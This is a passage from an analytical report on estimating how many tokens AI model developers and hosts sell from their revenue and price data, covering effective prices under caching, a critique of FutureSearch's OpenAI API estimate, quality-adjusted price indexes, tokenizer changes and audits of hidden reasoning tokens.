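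The same model can still be a different product at different hosts. In about 14% of the observations that Demirer and colleagues analysed, the response delay was more than five times that of the fastest host of the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists other differences, including reliability, safety filters and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. It concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service a customer receives.

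*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict the quality of the answers. One host's version of a model did nearly as well as normal on knowledge questions but very badly on multi-step reasoning. If a host reduces quality to save compute, it produces more tokens from the same processors, and the method could wrongly count this as higher productivity.

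An analyst could measure many of these differences and include them as observable characteristics. Speed needs extra care because a surge in demand can slow a host down. Chow and colleagues have an extension for characteristics that respond to demand shocks, but it requires an instrument, something that affects speed and is unrelated to the demand shock.

Estimates of demand are also puzzling. Demirer and colleagues compared day-to-day price changes across hosts of the same model and found an elasticity just above one. The theorem permits this, but an elasticity of 1.1 would imply a price 11 times marginal cost, which is hard to believe in a market that new firms keep entering. Customers may take longer than a day to switch, or hosts may keep prices low to attract them. Demirer and colleagues also say they could not fully rule out bias from hosts setting prices in response to demand.

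Hosts are the best case for the theorem, but a simpler method can also work for them. The more alike their services are, the closer they come to charging a single market price, and the easier it is to estimate their tokens by dividing revenue by that price. The theorem would be more useful for hosts that negotiate private prices. The public market could still provide a good test, because OpenRouter shows how many tokens each model's ten largest hosts process. A researcher could recover output from revenue and input data, then compare the result with those counts.

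### The data a statistics agency would need

OpenRouter's data are not enough to apply the theorem fully, because its customers are disproportionately young technology firms and hosts also sell outside OpenRouter. A national statistics agency could collect the missing data in a business survey.

| What to collect | Why the method needs it |
|---|---|
| A register of all hosts, including small ones and those that close | The sample has to represent the industry. The Chilean data covered only plants with ten or more workers, a cutoff that could exclude some hosts. |
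| Each host's revenue from open-weight models, for at least four periods | Renting out processors or reselling closed models involves different costs and demand. Past periods help separate demand from productivity. |
| Hours of short-term compute used for serving, and the price paid | This is the flexible input. Prices also show whether large hosts get better terms. |
| Staff, owned hardware and long-term contracts | Hosts set these before they see the period's demand. |
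| Speed, reliability, quantisation and independently tested answer quality | Hosts can share a demand curve only after the analyst accounts for these differences. |
| Requests for compute that suppliers refused | A rationed host's purchases do not reveal its productivity. |
| Total tokens from at least two hosts of different sizes, in every period | These counts fix the location and scale of output. |

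Ninety hosts would still be far fewer than the 391 plants in the smallest Chilean sample, so agencies in several countries might have to combine their data. With enough firms, they could also check whether the theorem applies. Its conditions imply more relationships in the data than the method needs, and Chow and colleagues point out that researchers can use the extra relationships to test the model.

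An agency that can require companies to answer all these questions could also ask them how many tokens they processed. Strauss and O'Reilly point to a precedent in the SEC's rules for oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce and the average price they receive, using common definitions. For future years, asking companies directly, with a standard definition of a token, would be easier and more accurate than using the theorem. The theorem would be more useful for past years, or for companies that report their revenue and inputs but not their output.

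## Dividing revenue by price to estimate tokens

An analyst who knows a developer's revenue and list prices can estimate token volume without the theorem by dividing revenue by price. This works only for sales billed by the token, so the analyst must first subtract revenue from flat-rate plans and resellers. The remaining sales have no single price, because a developer usually sells several models and charges different amounts for each model's fresh input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the model has processed recently and whose intermediate results the developer has kept, so processing it again takes less compute. Batch use, in which the customer accepts a delay, often costs half as much as standard use.

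### The effective price

Treat each combination of model, token type and service as a separate product, with its own price p and number of tokens q. Then

revenue = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

Dividing revenue by the total number of tokens gives the effective price. If s₁ is the first product's share of all tokens, s₂ the second's, and so on, then

effective price = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ,

and the number of tokens is revenue divided by the effective price.

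The average price per token can be far from the list price. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens for fresh input to Claude Opus 4.7, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and gets 1,000 back. The cached input costs 4.5 cents, the fresh input 5 cents and the output 2.5 cents. The total is 12 cents for 101,000 tokens, or about $1.19 per million, less than a quarter of the price of fresh input.

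The weights in the formula are shares of tokens, but an analyst is more likely to know shares of revenue. In that case, the correct method is to divide each model's revenue by its own price and add up the results. Using revenue shares as the weights can give a badly wrong estimate. If a developer earns $10 million, half from a model that costs $10 per million tokens and half from one that costs $0.50, it has sold 0.5 trillion tokens of the first and 10 trillion of the second, so the effective price is about $0.95. Weighting the two prices by revenue gives $5.25, and dividing total revenue by that gives 1.9 trillion tokens instead of 10.5 trillion.

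The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026), a commercial index, averages the list prices of the models that account for most spending on OpenRouter. It weights the models by spending and assumes that three-quarters of each model's tokens are input. On 22 October 2026, the average was $5.11 per million tokens. But the day's usage was 28.1 trillion tokens, which came to $32.0 million at list prices, or $1.14 per million. An analyst who divided the $32.0 million by $5.11 per million would get 6.3 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the total. The index is a reasonable measure of what a typical dollar buys, but it is unsuitable for estimating token volume from revenue.

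### Bounds when the mix is unknown

If the analyst knows the prices but nothing about the mix, the effective price could be anywhere between the lowest and the highest price on the list. This gives

revenue ÷ highest price ≤ tokens ≤ revenue ÷ lowest price.

The range of possible token counts is usually very wide. OpenAI's September 2026 list prices ran from $0.20 to $50 per million tokens, so $1 million of revenue could represent anywhere from 20 billion to 5 trillion tokens. Cached input and batch discounts would raise the upper figure.

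Nobody sells only output or only cached input, so in practice an analyst can narrow the range. For a single model the formula is simple. Let c be the share of tokens that are cached input and o the share that are output. At Opus 4.7's standard prices,

effective price = 5 − 4.5c + 20o.

Each extra percentage point of cached input lowers the average price by 4.5 cents per million tokens, and each point of output raises it by 20 cents. If customers send a share b of every type of token in batches at half price, the average price is 1 − b/2 times what it would be without batching.

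Limits on c and o set limits on the number of tokens. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports token shares for agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so most of what it sends is text the model has already processed. Cached input made up close to 60% of agents' tokens in January 2026 and just under 90% in September, when output was about 1%. If output is 1% in both months, the effective price of Opus 4.7 is $2.50 at the January cache share and $1.15 at the September share. The upper token estimate is then 2.2 times the lower one, compared with 50 times when the mix could be anything.

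### How much caching matters

In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) calculated an effective price of $0.99 per million tokens for agentic work on Opus 4.7. They based it on their own firm's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The firm, SemiAnalysis, researches chips and AI. It sent about 300 input tokens for every output token, and over 90% of its input was cached.

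The estimate is consistent with the published prices. With a 300:1 ratio, the effective price is $1.03 per million tokens if exactly 90% of input is cached and $0.99 if 91% is. However, Anthropic charges $6.25 instead of $5 for input that it stores for later reuse. If SemiAnalysis had paid that rate on all its uncached input, about 93% of its input would have had to be cached to reach $0.99. Without any caching, the same requests would have cost about $5.07.

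The table shows how many tokens $1 million of Opus 4.7 revenue would represent under different assumptions, with the same price list used throughout.

| Assumed mix | Effective price per million | Tokens for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All output | $25.00 | 40 billion |
| 3 input tokens per output token, no caching | $10.00 | 100 billion |
| 9 input tokens per output token, no caching | $7.00 | 143 billion |
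| 1% output, 60% cached | $2.50 | 400 billion |
| 1% output, 90% cached | $1.15 | 870 billion |
| SemiAnalysis's own usage | $0.99 | 1.01 trillion |
| All cached input | $0.50 | 2 trillion |

The second row uses The Grid's ratio of input to output. Analysts often use a fixed ratio like this to compare models, where it does little harm, but using it to estimate tokens from SemiAnalysis's bill would give a result that is wrong by a factor of ten.

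Applying $0.99 to all of Anthropic's Opus revenue would also be a mistake, because SemiAnalysis is an unusually heavy user. Nishball and colleagues say it consumes just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, more than five times as much as Meta. OpenRouter publishes the average prices its customers paid for Opus 4.7. In June 2026, the average input price ranged from $1.38 at the provider with the highest cache rate (83%) to $5.00 at one with no caching. By August, most providers' averages were between $1.64 and $2.97. If output was 1% of tokens, the August prices imply an overall effective price of roughly $1.90 to $3.20, two to three times SemiAnalysis's.

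We can also check the formula against these figures. At an 83.4% cache rate, cached input at $0.50 and uncached input at $5 average $1.25. If customers paid the higher storage rate on all uncached input, the average would be $1.45. The actual average, $1.38, lies between the two.

List prices and effective prices can move in opposite directions. In November 2025, Anthropic cut its Opus prices to $5 and $25 per million input and output tokens, from the $15 and $75 it charged for earlier models. Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's average revenue per token still rose, because most of its customers' usage moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus. An analyst who relied on Opus's list prices would have seen a two-thirds cut and greatly overestimated token growth.

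### FutureSearch's estimate for OpenAI

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published an estimate of OpenAI's API business in August 2024. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2026) reprints the estimate unchanged and assesses how well it held up. FutureSearch estimated that the API earned $41.3 million in June 2024 from 4.7 trillion input tokens and 530 billion output tokens, a ratio of about nine to one. It assumed that 70% of the traffic went to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, and 30% to the older GPT-4 Turbo.

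GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time, and GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. OpenAI did not yet offer a discount for cached input, which makes the calculation easier. For every million output tokens, a customer also paid for nine million input tokens, so:

- GPT-4o brought in 9 × $5 + $15 = $60.
- GPT-4 Turbo brought in 9 × $10 + $30 = $120.
- With a 70/30 split, the average was $78.

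Dividing $41.3 million by $78 gives about 529.5 billion output tokens, within about 0.1% of FutureSearch's 530 billion. Multiplying by nine gives 4.77 trillion input tokens, close to the 4.7 trillion that FutureSearch lists. An independent count of tokens would be very unlikely to match revenue this closely, especially when the input ratio and the model split are round numbers. FutureSearch also explains where its revenue figure came from but gives no separate source for the tokens. It almost certainly calculated the tokens from the revenue, so their agreement with list prices is not evidence that they are right.

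The revenue was itself an estimate. FutureSearch started with Sam Altman's statement in June 2024 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $3.4 billion, and subtracted its estimate of revenue from ChatGPT's paid plans. It assumed 7.72 million Plus subscribers at $20 a month, 1.19 million Enterprise seats at $50 and 980,000 Team seats at $25. These add up to about $2.86 billion a year, which leaves a little over $500 million. The profitability analysis used $496 million, or $41.3 million a month.

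Calculating API revenue as a remainder magnifies errors. ChatGPT's estimated revenue was almost six times the API's, so overstating it by 5% would understate the API's by nearly 30%, and the token estimate would be too low by the same proportion. FutureSearch's *OpenAI's Financials* later concluded from leaked subscriber numbers that its estimate of Team subscribers was far too high and that the true number was probably around 100,000. That correction alone would shift about $260 million a year from ChatGPT's estimated revenue to the API's. FutureSearch still thought its API figure was about right, which is possible if it had underestimated revenue from other plans.

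Other evidence suggests that API revenue was higher. Willison (2024) quotes a New York Times report, based on OpenAI's financial documents, that the company expected $1 billion in 2024 from other businesses using its technology. That averages $83 million a month, twice FutureSearch's figure for June. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since revenue may have been growing during the year and the category may include more than API sales. Still, the revenue figure could be wrong by a factor of two, apart from any error in the price.

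### Comparing the estimate with OpenAI's token rates

OpenAI has given a few figures that can test the estimate. According to Coconote's transcript of the company's October 2025 developer conference, Altman said that the API was processing "about 300 million tokens per minute" in 2023 and over 6 billion by the time of the speech. OpenAI (2025) also gives the 6 billion figure on its page for the event. The 2023 figure is slightly less certain, because Willison (2025) recorded it as 200 million in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. FutureSearch also uses 300 million and dates it to October 2023.

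At 300 million tokens a minute, the API would process about 13 trillion in a 30-day month. FutureSearch's total for June 2024 is 5.2 trillion, or about 120 million a minute. Even Willison's lower figure would give 8.6 trillion a month. Usage was also growing, and FutureSearch assumed a rate of about 10% a month between December 2023 and June 2024. If the API processed 13 trillion tokens in December, that growth would bring the monthly total to 23 trillion by June, more than four times FutureSearch's estimate.

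Changing the balance between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo cannot close this gap. The lowest standard price in FutureSearch's mix is $5 per million tokens, for GPT-4o input. Dividing $41.3 million by that price gives 8.3 trillion tokens, the most OpenAI could have sold at standard prices even if every token had been input. The reported rate is higher, so either the revenue figure was too low or some customers paid less than $5.

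Cheaper models are the most likely explanation. FutureSearch's analysis covers only GPT-4-class models, but it divides the revenue of the entire API among them. In mid-2024, OpenAI also sold GPT-3.5 Turbo for $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. With nine input tokens for each output token, GPT-3.5 Turbo's effective price was $0.60 per million tokens, compared with $7.80 for FutureSearch's mix. OpenAI's embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, cost as little as $0.02.

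Sales of GPT-3.5 Turbo could account for the whole difference without bringing in much money. To reach 13 trillion tokens on the same $41.3 million, OpenAI would have needed to sell about 8.4 trillion GPT-3.5 Turbo tokens and 4.6 trillion from the GPT-4-class models. The cheaper model would have provided 64% of the tokens but only 12% of the revenue. To reach 23 trillion, OpenAI would have needed the cheaper model to provide 83% of the tokens and 28% of the revenue. An analyst looking only at revenue could easily judge such a model too small to include.

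OpenAI's total revenue also shows that most of its tokens in 2023 must have come from cheap models. The original GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens, so 13 trillion tokens a month at that price would have brought in at least $390 million a month. In February 2024, OpenAI's total annualized revenue, including ChatGPT, was $2 billion, or about $167 million a month.

Batch discounts may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI was selling batch use at half price by the summer of 2024. But they could explain all of it only if nearly all customers used GPT-4o in batches, and many applications need an immediate answer. Altman also didn't specify which models the token rates covered. If the rates include embedding models, a large part of the 13 trillion tokens could have brought in almost no revenue.

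Figures from 2025 suggest that the effective price later fell well below FutureSearch's $7.80 per million tokens. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2025 that the API made up roughly a third of its $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, or about $275 million a month. In October the API was processing about 259 trillion tokens a month. Dividing the June revenue by the October volume gives $1.06 per million tokens, or about $2.12 if monthly revenue had doubled by October. An analyst still using $7.80 would have estimated only 35 trillion tokens a month from the $275 million.

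### How FutureSearch graded its work

In an assessment published on 7 August 2026, FutureSearch found that it had been clearly wrong to describe OpenAI's API as a declining business. It concluded that it had mistaken "a snapshot" for a trend when it saw prices falling faster than usage was growing in early 2024. The API's annualised revenue instead rose from FutureSearch's estimate of about $500 million to about $3.3 billion in a year.

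FutureSearch decided that nobody could grade its best-known result, a gross margin of about 75%, because OpenAI has never published a margin for the API alone and no outside analyst has published a comparable estimate for that month. It also considered its prediction that margins would stay above 50% through 2025 half right, because they did for paid products as a whole but apparently not for the newest models.

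The assessment cites OpenAI's increase from 300 million to 6 billion tokens a minute as evidence of the growth it had missed. It does not compare the 300 million with its June 2024 estimate of 120 million, although that comparison is the best available test of the token count. The margin also depends on that count, because FutureSearch used it to calculate how many chips OpenAI needed. I would therefore treat the 530 billion output tokens as an illustration of the method, not as a basis for other estimates.

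### Markets that publish both tokens and spending

A better test needs tokens and spending from the same set of sales, and OpenRouter has data on both. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the week of 5 January with the week of 16 November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%. An analyst who divided November's spending by January's price would have estimated only a 7.6-fold rise in tokens. The figures leave out free models, resellers' traffic and customers who use their own accounts with a developer.

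Suppose an analyst had an exact token count for January and afterwards saw only spending. Assuming a constant effective price, the analyst would estimate that usage had grown 7.6-fold by November. The actual growth factor was almost six times that. Even an exact token count can therefore become useless as a baseline within a year.

List prices would not have solved this, because much of the fall probably came from changes in what customers bought. Agents first used more tokens than people on OpenRouter on 6 February, and by the end of September they used seven times as many. With Opus 4.7, cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, and output costs five times as much as fresh input. More than half of people's tokens are fresh input and around 12% are output, so at those ratios their average token costs at least 1.1 times the price of fresh input. For an agent with 90% cached input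 and 1% output, the average is 0.23 times that price. The effective price per token can therefore fall by about 80% when an agent replaces a person, even if both use the same model at the same list prices.

Agents' own costs also fell. Raising their cached share from 60% to 90% cuts the effective price by a little over half at the same relative prices. The rest of the decline came from other changes, including a move to cheaper models. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows the extent of that move. In one week in early December, the most-used model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 77.8 trillion tokens, compared with 9.8 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. The mix can also change very quickly. Usage of Tencent's Hy4 Flash fell 65% that week.

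Revenue became less informative about usage as the year went on. OpenRouter's price elasticity, which compares the growth in tokens with the fall in prices, was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. At an elasticity of one, higher usage offsets lower prices and spending stays the same. The market was close to this point in the latest four-week comparison, in which tokens rose by 39% while spending growth rounded to zero.

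EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a different comparison. Paid tokens rose 79% from October to November, while the average price fell 39% and spending rose only 8%.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes OpenRouter's customers as mostly developers and others who want the newest models, and considers the data useful for showing the direction of change. These customers can also switch models easily, so the average price may have fallen further on OpenRouter than among companies that buy directly from one model developer.

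Data from Ramp, which manages spending for US businesses, also show tokens growing faster than spending, though by a smaller margin. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that usage among Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold. Those figures imply a 58% fall in the average price, but Tunguz gives 43%, so the numbers may not all cover the same purchases. According to Fortune (2026), the effective price for businesses on Ramp fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 by September. The most advanced models' share of their usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

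An analyst could use such a price series to estimate growth in the number of tokens sold without knowing the number itself. If a developer's revenue stayed the same from March to September while its effective price fell by 41%, as prices did on Ramp, it sold about 1.7 times as many tokens in September as in March. The analyst doesn't need to know the mix in either month, but has to assume that the developer's prices moved in line with those in the series.

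That assumption is hard to defend, because the available series disagree. Vercel's AI Gateway connects applications to many models. Its average price per token rose by almost 20% in May and was flat in June (Vercel, 2026), while Ramp's price was below its March peak in both months. Prices on the gateway also differ widely between developers. In June, Anthropic received 61% of spending for 32% of the tokens, while open-weight models received under 4% for 29%, so an average Anthropic token cost more than 13 times as much as an average open-weight one. Dividing revenue by a market-wide price would therefore greatly overstate Anthropic's tokens and greatly understate those of a company that hosts open models.

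Data for a single developer would be better, but using it would still require an estimate of the mix of its models. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) calculates OpenAI's billings on OpenRouter from its tokens, the reverse of estimating tokens from revenue. Its estimate jumped from about $650,000 on 24 November to $4.72 million the next day, then fell to about $720,000 on the 26th, while the number of tokens stayed between 1.65 and 1.89 trillion a day. A change in the estimated mix is a much more likely explanation than customers spending seven times as much for one day.

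One expensive model can have this effect. In Vantage's figures for 27 November, GPT-6.2 Astra accounts for 6.6% of OpenAI's tokens and 69.5% of its billings, while GPT-6 Luna accounts for 49% of the tokens and 1.9% of the billings. Vantage also seems to have used the wrong price for Astra. It lists Astra at $24 and $120, three times the launch prices of $8 and $40 given in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026). At the lower prices, Astra would still bring in more than any other OpenAI model on OpenRouter, but the estimate of OpenAI's total billings that day would fall by nearly half.

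## Unobserved quality and the changing meaning of a token

Revenue is a better guide to the value of what a developer sells than to its volume, because a developer can earn the same amount from many ordinary tokens or from fewer, better ones. Suppose customers care only about quality multiplied by tokens, so they will pay twice as much for a token from a model that is twice as good. Then

revenue = price per unit of quality × quality per token × number of tokens.

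If quality per token doubles and the number of tokens halves, revenue doesn't change. The table shows two imaginary developers in this position.

| Per day | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 10 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $2 |
| Quality per token | 1 | 2 |
| Quality × tokens | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
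| Spending on compute | $4 million | $4 million |

An analyst who sees only revenue and compute spending has identical data for developers A and B, even though A sells twice as many tokens. The analyst could tell them apart by knowing each developer's price, so the ambiguity matters when customers pay private prices or when the analyst uses a price index that already adjusts for quality.

### How the 2026 theorem treats quality

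To count lasting quality differences as part of productivity, Chow and colleagues multiply each firm's output by its quality and divide its price by the same number. They assume that demand depends only on these quality-adjusted figures. Let f be the log output that a firm's inputs alone would yield, ω its log productivity and δ the log quality of its product. Then

log quality-adjusted output = f + ω + δ.

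Revenue depends on ω and δ only through their sum, which Chow and colleagues call revenue productivity. (Kirov and colleagues use the same term for a measure that includes the price.) In the table, developer A is twice as productive as developer B, and B's tokens are twice as good as A's. Because ω + δ is the same for both, the method would estimate the same output and price for each.

A token count from A would not help the analyst estimate B's output, because an anchor fixes constants that all firms share and quality differs between firms. If A disclosed its 10 trillion tokens, the analyst would conclude that B had also sold 10 trillion, twice the true number. Chow and colleagues say that separating productivity from quality would require further assumptions or measurements, such as proxies for quality or direct data on prices or quantities.

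The method applies most directly if productivity and quality persist at the same rate. Suppose a firm keeps 90% of a lead in log productivity from one year to the next, but only 50% of a lead in log quality. Firms A and B both start with twice the revenue productivity of a typical firm, but A's lead comes entirely from productivity and B's entirely from quality. A year later, A will still be 87% ahead and B only 41%. The method relies on predicting next year's sum of log productivity and log quality from this year's sum, which is not enough in this case. AI developers may well be in this situation, because a cheaper way of running models can save money for years, while a lead in quality may last only until a rival's next release.

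Treating quality as extra quantity also implies that enough tokens from a weak model can replace a token from a strong one. This may be reasonable for routine work such as sorting emails, but it is much less reasonable for a hard proof. If a model can't produce the proof, a customer can't get it by buying more of that model's tokens.

The combined measure is the right one for welfare analysis because customers benefit from better products as well as from more of them. Chow and colleagues estimate that market power caused welfare losses of about 3–6% of revenue in Chile's three largest manufacturing industries in 1996. Their estimate does not require knowing whether a plant made more goods or better ones.

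A monitor who wants to know the number of tokens or arithmetic operations does need to separate the two. If B's model uses four times as many operations per token as A's, B performs twice as many operations in total. If both models use the same number per token, B performs half as many. The recovered output is the same in both cases. Prices aren't enough to distinguish the cases either, since *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that models using similar numbers of parameters for each token can have different list prices.

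### New tokenizers

Even an exact token count can mislead, because the amount of text in a token varies. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a figure of roughly four characters per token in English and notes that it varies by language and type of content. The amount also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which developers sometimes change between models.

Claude Sonnet 5 has the same standard price per token as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the same text produces "approximately 30% more tokens". In Willison's own tests, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 42% more tokens in English, 33% more in Spanish and 1% more in Chinese, and a large Python file took 27% more.

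At the standard price, a customer who sends the same English document to the new model therefore pays 42% more. An analyst who divides revenue by price will correctly find 42% more tokens, even though the customer has sent no more text. Anthropic initially charged $2 per million input tokens instead of $3. This discount cut the price per token by a third but the price of processing English text by only about 5%, because text that had cost $3 now took 1.42 million tokens and cost $2.84.

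Anthropic had made a similar change with Opus 4.7, which it estimated would produce up to 35% more tokens than Opus 4.6. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* found increases of 32–34% for long prompts and 42–45% for short ones. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* describes the Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 launches as hidden price increases.

Whether to correct for the change depends on what the monitor is measuring. If two models need the same arithmetic per token, splitting the same text into more tokens takes more arithmetic, so the higher count is the right one for estimating compute. But the higher count overstates growth in how heavily people use a model. Correcting that requires knowing what customers send, because the size of the correction depends on the text. A developer whose customers mostly write in Chinese would need almost no correction.

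### More tokens per answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer, and the customer pays for these as well. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, the model used an average of 8,728 tokens per answer and got 77.1% right, compared with 1,943 tokens and 53.0% without it. That is about 11,300 tokens per correct answer with reasoning and 3,700 without. At a constant price per token, a correct answer costs about three times as much with reasoning, although some customers will pay that for the higher accuracy.

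*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared the cost of solving 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of them at an average of 2.3 cents per attempt. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30, but at 21.6 cents per attempt. At those rates, $1 million of revenue could represent 43 million attempts by Terra or fewer than 5 million by Fable 5. The cost also varied greatly between problems. Fable 5's most expensive attempt cost 19 times its median.

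Token prices do not reliably show which model will be cheaper for a given job. Moon cites Chen and colleagues, who found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. Customers can also use an "effort" setting to change how much a model reasons. In Moon's test, explicitly requesting high effort from Claude Sonnet 5 raised the average cost from 7.0 to 8.0 cents, even though high effort was already the documented default. There was no detectable change in accuracy.

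A monitor calculating the rate of misuse per request therefore needs more than an estimate of tokens. If customers turn on reasoning, their token use can rise 4.5-fold, as in the Qwen test, without any change in the number of requests.

### Billed tokens that customers cannot count

Developers often hide most of the reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), reasoning tokens aren't visible through the API but "are billed as output tokens". Customers typically receive the answer, a summary of the reasoning and a token count. In one example from the paper, the count included 2,624 reasoning tokens.

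Hidden reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that they accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost when models used reasoning. For GPT-5.5 on a set of difficult science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next higher setting. An analyst who estimated the mix of input and output from visible answers would therefore greatly underestimate output, counting only a tenth of the billed output tokens if 90% were hidden.

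Researchers have looked for ways to check reported token counts. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit has to work without access to the full reasoning, which developers want to keep private. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that the developer make a verifiable commitment to its hidden tokens. An auditor would use the commitment to check their number, then test whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how much reasoning a prompt and answer should have needed and compares that with the reported count.

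Neither approach is conclusive. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token Inflation* that auditors need evidence the developer doesn't control to establish the true token count. In Moon's study, the reported token usage matched the money deducted from the account. This confirms that Moon paid for the reported number of tokens, but it can't show that the models generated that many.

This research shows that customers can't verify their bills, not that developers overcharge. An analyst who divides revenue by price therefore gets the number of billed tokens, which matches the number the models processed only if the developer counts accurately.

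### Price indexes that adjust for quality

If quality is the problem, one remedy is to measure it and adjust prices accordingly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, does this for list prices between January 2025 and July 2026, using 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability. Zhu then fits a hedonic index, which relates price to quality:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect.

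Here β is the extra amount customers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability. Zhu compares the result with a matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model from month to month.

The matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They release a more capable one at a similar price, and a matched-model index does not capture the improvement. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, so the entire 40% fall came from better models.

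An analyst could use the hedonic index to convert revenue growth into growth in quality-adjusted output, the same kind of quantity that the theorem recovers. Suppose a developer's revenue doubles in a year. If its quality-adjusted price falls by 40%, its quality-adjusted output rises 3.3-fold. But if its price per token rises by 7%, as the average list price did, it sells only 1.9 times as many tokens. Using the hedonic index to estimate token growth would overstate the growth factor by almost 80%.

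The index also depends heavily on how Zhu measures capability. Different choices gave annual falls of between 29% and 59%, which would put growth in quality-adjusted output in this example between 2.8-fold and 4.9-fold. Much of the uncertainty comes from six benchmarks that some models may have seen in training. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but with one method it reduced the estimated annual fall from 59% to 32%, because adjusting prices requires knowing how much better one model is than another, as well as which is better.

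Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when the index first included several cheap and capable new models, and there was no clear decline between January and July 2026. Applying the annual rate to a single quarter's revenue could therefore give a badly wrong estimate. Zhu had only list prices, so the index misses any change in private discounts.

### Prices for a fixed benchmark score

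A simpler approach is to track the lowest price at which any model achieves a chosen benchmark score. This requires benchmark results and prices but no statistical model relating the two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found rapid declines in *The Price of Progress*, which Zhu gives as five- to tenfold a year.

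The rate of price decline depends greatly on the benchmark score being matched. According to Zhu, an earlier Epoch AI analysis by Cottier and colleagues found declines ranging from ninefold to 900-fold a year. These figures track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, but many customers move to better models instead. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. If a developer's revenue stays flat while the benchmark-matched price falls tenfold, its customers could be getting ten times as many answers of the old quality, or the same number of much better ones.

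Prices per token also don't reflect models' growing use of reasoning. Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu summarises, therefore track the cost of completing a task with the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting. They estimate that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own index of cost per task shows no clear fall, but this is weak evidence against their estimate, because the index covers only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options and applies token counts from July or August 2026 to all the earlier months.

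Regular measurements of tokens per task would allow a better index. An analyst could then convert revenue into completed tasks, at least for a developer whose customers use its models for work resembling the benchmark. The analyst would need a different price per task for a developer that earns most of its money from long coding jobs than for one whose customers mainly summarise documents.

### A common definition of a token

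For a monitor who wants to measure volume, a standard unit would be more useful than an adjustment for quality. OpenRouter already counts text with its own tokenizer, which makes models easier to compare. For prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 used about 1.25 tokens for every OpenRouter token, and Opus 4.7 used about 1.65. At those ratios, a trillion Opus 4.6 tokens would be about 800 billion OpenRouter tokens, and a trillion Opus 4.7 tokens would be about 610 billion. The ratios are approximate because they come from ordinary traffic rather than identical text.

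Characters are another possible unit. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can produce the same word from different tokens. "Damascus" could be two tokens or four, and a customer who sees only the word can't tell which. The paper proposes charging by the character, which would remove the incentive to report a split with more tokens and let customers check the length of any text they can see. The length of hidden reasoning would still need an independent check.

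A regulator would also have to decide which tokens count. Excluding cached input, for example, would have cut agents' September total on OpenRouter by a factor of almost ten. Reporting fresh input, cached input, visible output and hidden reasoning separately would avoid this choice and give analysts the token mix they need to calculate an effective price.

Developers could convert their current records to a common unit fairly easily if they still have the text. For past traffic they have deleted, they would have to rely on conversion ratios like OpenRouter's, which vary with the language and the length of the prompt. Estimating compute from the converted counts would still require each model's operations per token.

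## Subscriptions, free use, discounts and resale

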